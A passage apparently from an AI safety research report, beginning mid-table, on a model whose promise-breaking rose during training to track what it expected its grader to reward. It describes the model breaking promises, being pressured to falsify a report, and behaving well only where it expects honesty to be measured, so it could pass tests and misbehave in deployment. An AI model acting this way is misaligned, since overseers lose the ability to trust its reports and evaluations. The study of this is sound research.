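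|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A similar gap appeared when the model was under pressure to falsify a report. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the method depends on the model absorbing the invented facts.

None of these models had a cost limit, so the experiments do not show that constrained training makes a model follow its grader, or that a limit would fail to restrain a model that does. In the last column, where the grader was supposed to reward honesty, the late model broke its promise less often than the early one, which suggests that a correct measurement could restrain such a model well.

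The danger arises when the model expects the measurement to miss the harm. Suppose a developer allows broken promises in at most 10% of cases, but tests only cases where the model expects the grader to reward honesty. The late model, which breaks its promise in 9% of those cases, would pass. If it expected a different grader in deployment, it might break its promise in most cases, even though every test measurement was correct.
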